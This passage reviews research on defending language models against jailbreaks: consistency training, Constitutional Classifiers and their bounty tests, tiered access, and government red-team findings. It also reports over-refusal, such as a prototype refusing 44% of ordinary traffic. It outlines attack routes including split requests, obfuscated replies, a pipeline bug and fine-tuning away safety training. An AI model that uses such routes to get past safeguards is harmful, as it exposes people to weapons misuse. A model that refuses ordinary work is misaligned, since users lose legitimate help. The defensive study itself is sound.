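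The forecasts missed by an average of 1.7 powers of ten, or a factor of 50. That is more than one would expect from those percentages, so some forecasts must have missed by a factor of thousands. In most of the large misses, the forecast and the true probability were probably both negligible, because the average difference between forecast and truth was below 0.02. An underestimate would give a developer false confidence, so it is useful that the forecasts were too low only 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores.

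In a smaller experiment that was closer to real use, the researchers sampled whole replies from Claude 3.5 Haiku and checked them for a key term from the harmful instructions. In 75% of cases, the method correctly predicted whether the worst prompt's success rate would exceed 50%.

They also found that the total risk can be high even when no single prompt works well. If 100,000 prompts each succeed once in 50,000 attempts on average, trying each prompt once gives an 86% chance of at least one success.

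All these forecasts assume that prompts in deployment come from the same distribution as the test prompts, and that attackers don't adapt to the model's replies. The method therefore estimates how often prompts like the tested ones will succeed, but it doesn't cover new kinds of attack. Jones and colleagues acknowledge both limits. They suggest also tracking the highest elicitation probability during deployment, which would give a developer some warning as users' prompts change.

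### Training for the same answer under changed wording

A developer can try to make a model's refusals depend less on context. Deeper refusal training teaches the model to refuse even after it has begun a harmful reply. Consistency training teaches it to answer a disguised request as it would answer the plain one.

Han, Fujimoto and colleagues (2026), in *On-Policy Consistency Training Improves LLM Safety with Minimal Capability Degradation*, start with two copies of a model. One stays frozen and receives the plain harmful request x, which it normally refuses. The other receives a jailbroken version x̃ and writes a reply y. For each token of the reply, training compares the probabilities that the two copies give it:

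$$\delta_t = \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid y_{<t}, \tilde{x}) - \log \pi_T(y_t \mid y_{<t}, x),$$

where π_θ is the copy in training and π_T the frozen one. If the jailbreak makes the first copy open with "Sure" 90% of the time, and the frozen copy would open that way once in a thousand replies to the plain request, δ is log 900, or 6.8. The update then makes "Sure" less likely after the jailbreak.

Summing these differences over a reply and averaging over many replies gives a KL divergence, as in the usual penalty, but with a different reference. The usual penalty keeps the model close to how its starting version would respond to the jailbreak, while consistency training keeps it close to how the starting version would respond to the plain request. In the earlier example, a jailbreak raised the probability of a harmful answer from 1 in 88,000 to 1 in 220. If the model matched its frozen copy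 perfectly, the probability would stay at 1 in 88,000 under the jailbreak. Su and colleagues changed the reference in a similar way when they modified DPO.

Han and colleagues trained three open models on 100 harmful requests and jailbroken versions of them. For comparison, they also used an older kind of consistency training, in which the model learns to copy refusals it wrote in advance. Before training, a fixed set of new jailbreaks worked on 32% to 38% of requests. After training with either method, they worked on less than 5%.

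They then used reinforcement learning to train a separate attacker model against each defended model, and gave each attacker up to 40 attempts at each of 83 new requests. The table shows the percentage of requests on which the attacker succeeded, along with percentage scores on tests of advanced science, mathematics and exact instruction-following.

| Model | Consistency training | Attack success | Science | Mathematics | Instructions |
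|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | None | 95 | 40.9 | 89.2 | 84.3 |
| | Copying refusals | 16.9 | 39.4 | 87.6 | 45.3 |
| | On its own replies | 0 | 43.4 | 88.6 | 68.4 |
| Qwen3-8B | None | 100 | 57.1 | 80.8 | 84.1 |
| | Copying refusals | 12.0 | 16.7 | 57.4 | 76.9 |
| | On its own replies | 1.2 | 37.9 | 59.2 | 76.2 |
| gpt-oss-20b | None | 94 | 62.6 | 90.6 | 74.1 |
| | Copying refusals | 0 | 3.5 | 6.8 | 10.2 |
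| | On its own replies | 0 | 57.6 | 88.4 | 62.1 |

Attack success drops by a very large amount, although a true rate of about 4% could still produce zero successes in 83 requests. The capability degradation is "minimal", as the title claims, only compared with the older method. Qwen3-8B lost a third of its science score and about a quarter of its mathematics score, and Han and colleagues don't report any retraining to check whether the abilities were gone. The older method's perfect defence of gpt-oss-20b means little, because the defended model scored far below chance on a multiple-choice science test and evidently no longer gave usable answers to anything.

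All the jailbreaks in the training set put the request into a role play or an invented scenario, and the attacker model learned from examples of the same kind. So the result doesn't show how the models would handle an unfamiliar language or encoding, where mismatched generalization would most likely appear. The method also needs a frozen copy that reliably refuses the plain request. The researchers didn't compare the method with RLHF or DPO.

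The same procedure reduced sycophancy, here the tendency to adopt a wrong answer the user suggested, from 15.4% to 8.1% on average over three models. So it seems to be a fairly general way to make a model disregard part of its prompt, which is the kind of defence the mixture picture supports.

### Classifiers around the model

A separate network, called a classifier, can score a prompt or a reply for harm, and a program blocks whatever scores too high. The classifier doesn't change how likely the model is to write a harmful answer. If a jailbreak succeeds against the model half the time and the classifier misses 5% of harmful replies, the user gets a harmful reply once in 40 attempts, provided the two failures are independent. Attackers will look for prompts where the failures aren't independent, so developers have to measure how often both fail by having people attack the whole system.

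*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025) describes how Anthropic builds such a system. The developers first write a "constitution", a plain-language list of the kinds of content to allow and to block. It might allow explanations of school chemistry and block advice on purifying restricted chemicals. A language model without refusal training then writes sample prompts and replies for every category. These samples are translated, paraphrased and rewritten in the style of known jailbreaks. The developers fine-tune two classifiers on the results.

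One classifier scores the prompt, and another estimates, after every token of the reply, the probability that the complete reply will be harmful. The program cuts the reply off once that estimate passes a threshold. The second classifier has to judge the reply before it is complete because users see it while the model is still writing.

Anthropic offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, meaning a single approach that would get detailed answers to ten forbidden questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The researchers estimate that about 183 people actively took part and spent a total of at least 3,000 hours on it. An answer counted if it contained at least half the detail of an answer from an unrestricted model. None of the 113 reports they submitted met that standard on all ten questions, though nine met it on more than six. By the stricter standard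 of full detail, the most successful participant got answers to six questions across all their reports.

Willison (2025), a software developer and blogger, was disappointed by the focus on universal jailbreaks, because a jailbreak that works on only some of the questions would also show worrying gaps. Sharma and colleagues reply in effect that a non-expert needs many correct answers in a row. If each step of a ten-step process independently has a 60% chance of a detailed answer, a user gets all ten only 0.6% of the time. They present their own version of this argument as an illustration, not an estimate. The argument is fair for long processes but weaker for a user who needs one missing step and can find the rest elsewhere.

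The prototype was seriously flawed because it refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Anthropic's Claude.ai service. A threshold that strict may account for part of its success. One report appeared at first to describe a universal jailbreak, but a programming error had let up to 128 more tokens through after the classifier flagged a reply. A sound classifier can therefore fail because of the software that connects it to the model.

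On a sample of the participants' prompts, a model with no safety training gave harmful answers about 16% of the time. Safety training lowered this only to 14%, while adding the input classifier lowered it to 2% and adding both classifiers lowered it to 0.5%. The starting figure is probably low because participants had toned down their questions to get past the safeguards. They wrote these prompts to defeat refusals, so the comparison shows little about how safety training handles plain requests. But it suggests that when people are trying to get past the safeguards, classifiers prevent far more harmful answers than safety training does.

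Sharma and colleagues then built a more practical version with smaller classifiers and many more examples of harmless content. It lowered the success rate of automatically generated jailbreaks about chemical weapons from 86% to 4.4%. It also raised the compute needed to run the model by 23.7% and the refusal rate on ordinary traffic by 0.38 percentage points. That increase in refusals, about 19 in their sample of 5,000 conversations, wasn't statistically significant, although it was more noticeable for questions about chemistry.

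Even a small rate of wrongful refusals affects many people. At 0.38%, a million conversations would include 3,800 extra refusals. If ten of those conversations came from people seeking a weapon, nearly everyone the system refused would be innocent.

In February 2025 Anthropic invited the public to attack a guarded model, this time with eight questions about chemical weapons. According to Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), a blog post with the same title as the paper, 339 participants spent about 3,700 hours on it. Nobody got the model to answer all eight questions in the first five days. Four participants then did, one with a universal jailbreak and another with a borderline case.

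This is consistent with the earlier result. If people found universal jailbreaks on average once every 3,700 hours, a 3,000-hour test would find none about 44% of the time. Anthropic points out that the demonstration was easier than a real attack. Participants learned immediately from an automatic grader whether an answer was detailed enough, whereas a criminal could learn this only by trying the instructions. The company also didn't update the classifiers or investigate suspicious users during the week. Both points are reasonable, though real attackers also have more than a week.

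### A cheaper successor

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports two weaknesses of the first design. An attacker could split a harmful request into harmless-looking pieces scattered through a prompt, or have the model reply in terms that looked harmless to a classifier that checked only the reply. Such attacks carried a "jailbreak tax", meaning they made the model less capable. Two of them lowered Claude Opus 4's accuracy on hard science questions from 74.2%, one to 32.3% and the other to 49%. But the gap between the two results suggests that attackers could find others that reduce accuracy less.

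The researchers fixed this with a single classifier that scores the reply together with the prompt. It used 50% more compute than the original pair of classifiers, so they split the work into two stages. A lightweight first stage checks every exchange and passes suspicious ones to a better classifier, so a false alarm in the first stage uses some extra compute but doesn't by itself lead to a refusal.

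In the final version, the first stage is a linear probe, a weighted sum of activations that the guarded model already computes. For an open model with 27 billion parameters, a probe on every layer would need about 377,000 operations per token, compared with about 8 billion for a separate classifier with 4 billion parameters. Training such a probe is awkward because the labels apply to whole exchanges, and a harmful reply may begin with harmless text. The researchers average the score over 16 tokens so that one odd word doesn't trigger the probe. They also concentrate the training on the places where the score is highest, so that the probe doesn't have to treat a harmless opening as harmful.

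The probe and the separate classifier tend to make different mistakes, and combining them worked better than either alone. The probe's success fits the evidence from *Any-Depth Alignment* that a model's internal state registers harmful content even while the model is producing it.

Participants tried to get each system to answer eight target questions. In the table, a "serious" jailbreak is one that got the system to answer more than five of them in at least half the detail an unguarded model gives.

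| System | Cost relative to the original | Serious jailbreaks found | Attempts | Ordinary traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100% | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% |
| One classifier for prompt and reply | 150% | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Two stages | 27.8% | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Two stages with a probe | 3.5% | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% |

The clearest result is the saving in compute. If the original pair added about 24% to the compute needed to run a model, as Sharma and colleagues' version did, the final system would add less than 1%. The fall in wrongful refusals is smaller than it first appears, because Cunningham and colleagues compare their 0.05% with the earlier paper's 0.38%, but their own rebuilt version of the original design already had a rate of 0.073%.

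The gain in robustness is plausible but less certain, because the counts are small. If the first and last systems in the table were equally easy to break per attempt, a split at least as favourable to the last one would occur by chance about 15% of the time. The tests also differed in which model was guarded and, in part, in the questions and payments.

Participants spent an estimated 1,736 hours attacking the final system. They found one serious jailbreak, which took 30 hours, and no universal jailbreak. The bounty programme had also found no universal jailbreak for the two-stage system without a probe, but according to a footnote, experts outside the programme did, using automated tools and substantial effort. When a bounty programme finds no universal jailbreak, that is therefore evidence about attackers with skills and incentives like its participants', and better-equipped attackers may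 still find one.

### Different safeguards for different users

A strict classifier blocks some legitimate requests, such as those from a security team testing its own software. Developers can reduce this problem by giving approved users a version with fewer restrictions. They then accept that the model has the capability and try to control who can use it.

According to VPNCentral's *Anthropic Disputes Claude Fable 5 Jailbreak Claims After Pliny Posts Alleged Bypass* (2026), Anthropic took this approach in June 2026, when it launched Claude Fable 5 for the public and Claude Mythos 5 for approved users in high-trust settings. Anthropic says that government bodies, private firms and its own staff spent thousands of hours attacking Fable's safeguards before the launch, and that no tester had yet found a universal jailbreak. It calls the safeguards substantially more effective than those of any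 earlier model. Soon after the launch, the pseudonymous researcher Pliny the Liberator claimed to have bypassed them. Anthropic disputed that his examples showed a real jailbreak of its core safeguards.

The safeguards that protect the public version also caused it to refuse legitimate requests. Anthropic acknowledges that many users found them too broad. Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI who had joined Anthropic the month before, praised the model but called its safeguards "a little too trigger-happy for launch" (Fortune, 2026). A second tier makes such strictness easier to defend, since some of the experts who need the blocked material can get it there, but it does little for a student or an independent researcher whom the company hasn't approved.

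Tiers also depend on knowing who the user is. On June 12, the US government imposed export controls that barred foreign nationals from both models. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone until the government lifted the controls at the end of the month. Approving a limited number of organisations is much easier than checking every user's nationality. But someone who steals an approved account, or misuses their own, may not need a jailbreak to reach the restricted capabilities.

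### How much effort an attack now takes

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, measures safeguards partly by how long its experts need to get past them. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* describes two models released six months apart. For certain kinds of malicious request, the better-protected one took 40 times as much expert effort to jailbreak. Computer Weekly reported that the time AISI needed to find a universal jailbreak rose from minutes to several hours over several generations of models.

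That progress is uneven even within a single model. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk on the institute's red-teaming, the speaker describes a model that took about five hours to jailbreak for biological misuse requests and about ten minutes for other kinds of harm. The speaker attributes the improvement to developers' effort and investment rather than to more capable models, and adds that all the models remain vulnerable.

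The thirtyfold difference is informative because both attacks targeted the same model. If safety training had simply made a harmful character rarer, protection would probably be roughly similar across subjects. The difference looks more like the result of separate protections, each as strong as the developer chose to make it. Some of these may be classifiers, which the speaker names as one of the investments, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of training on the model itself.

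A determined team can still jailbreak current systems, so a single refusal is weak evidence that a model will withstand a long search for prompts that work. *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (The Star, May 2026) reported that AISI's red team had recently got hacking advice from OpenAI's newest chatbot in about six hours. Another system, which the article doesn't name, refused to explain how to make a lethal mixture, but gave detailed instructions after an algorithm had sent it thousands of prompts.

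The AI Security Institute says its joint testing of biological safeguards with OpenAI and Anthropic found dozens of vulnerabilities, including new routes to universal jailbreaks. In February 2026 it also announced an automated technique that produces universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. If such tools spread, the number of hours experts need to jailbreak a system will become a poorer measure of its protection, because computation will replace part of their labour.

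It is also hard to convert hours into risk. A novice might never manage what takes an expert six hours. But a universal jailbreak has to be found only once. If it takes 30 hours to find and 100 people use it, that is 18 minutes of work per user. The developer's best response is to detect and block the jailbreak before many people have used it, so the speed of that response matters as much as the hours needed to find the jailbreak.

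### Why open-weight models can't rely on outside classifiers

All of this assumes that the developer runs the model. When a developer publishes the weights, users can run the network on their own machines and leave the classifier out. They can also leave out a probe, because it is a separate calculation even though it works on the model's own activations. The developer can't see an attack in progress, close an account or add a new safeguard to copies already downloaded.

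The protection therefore has to be in the weights. Consistency training can add some protection there, and one of the models Han and colleagues defended, gpt-oss-20b, has open weights, but their attacker could only send prompts. Someone with the weights can retrain the model instead, and about ten harmful examples have been enough to undo ordinary safety training. Data filtering has resisted far more retraining, at least for precise knowledge.

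A company that offers an open-weight model as an online service can still put classifiers around its own copy. That will stop some casual misuse, but anyone with suitable hardware can download the same weights and run them without the classifiers.
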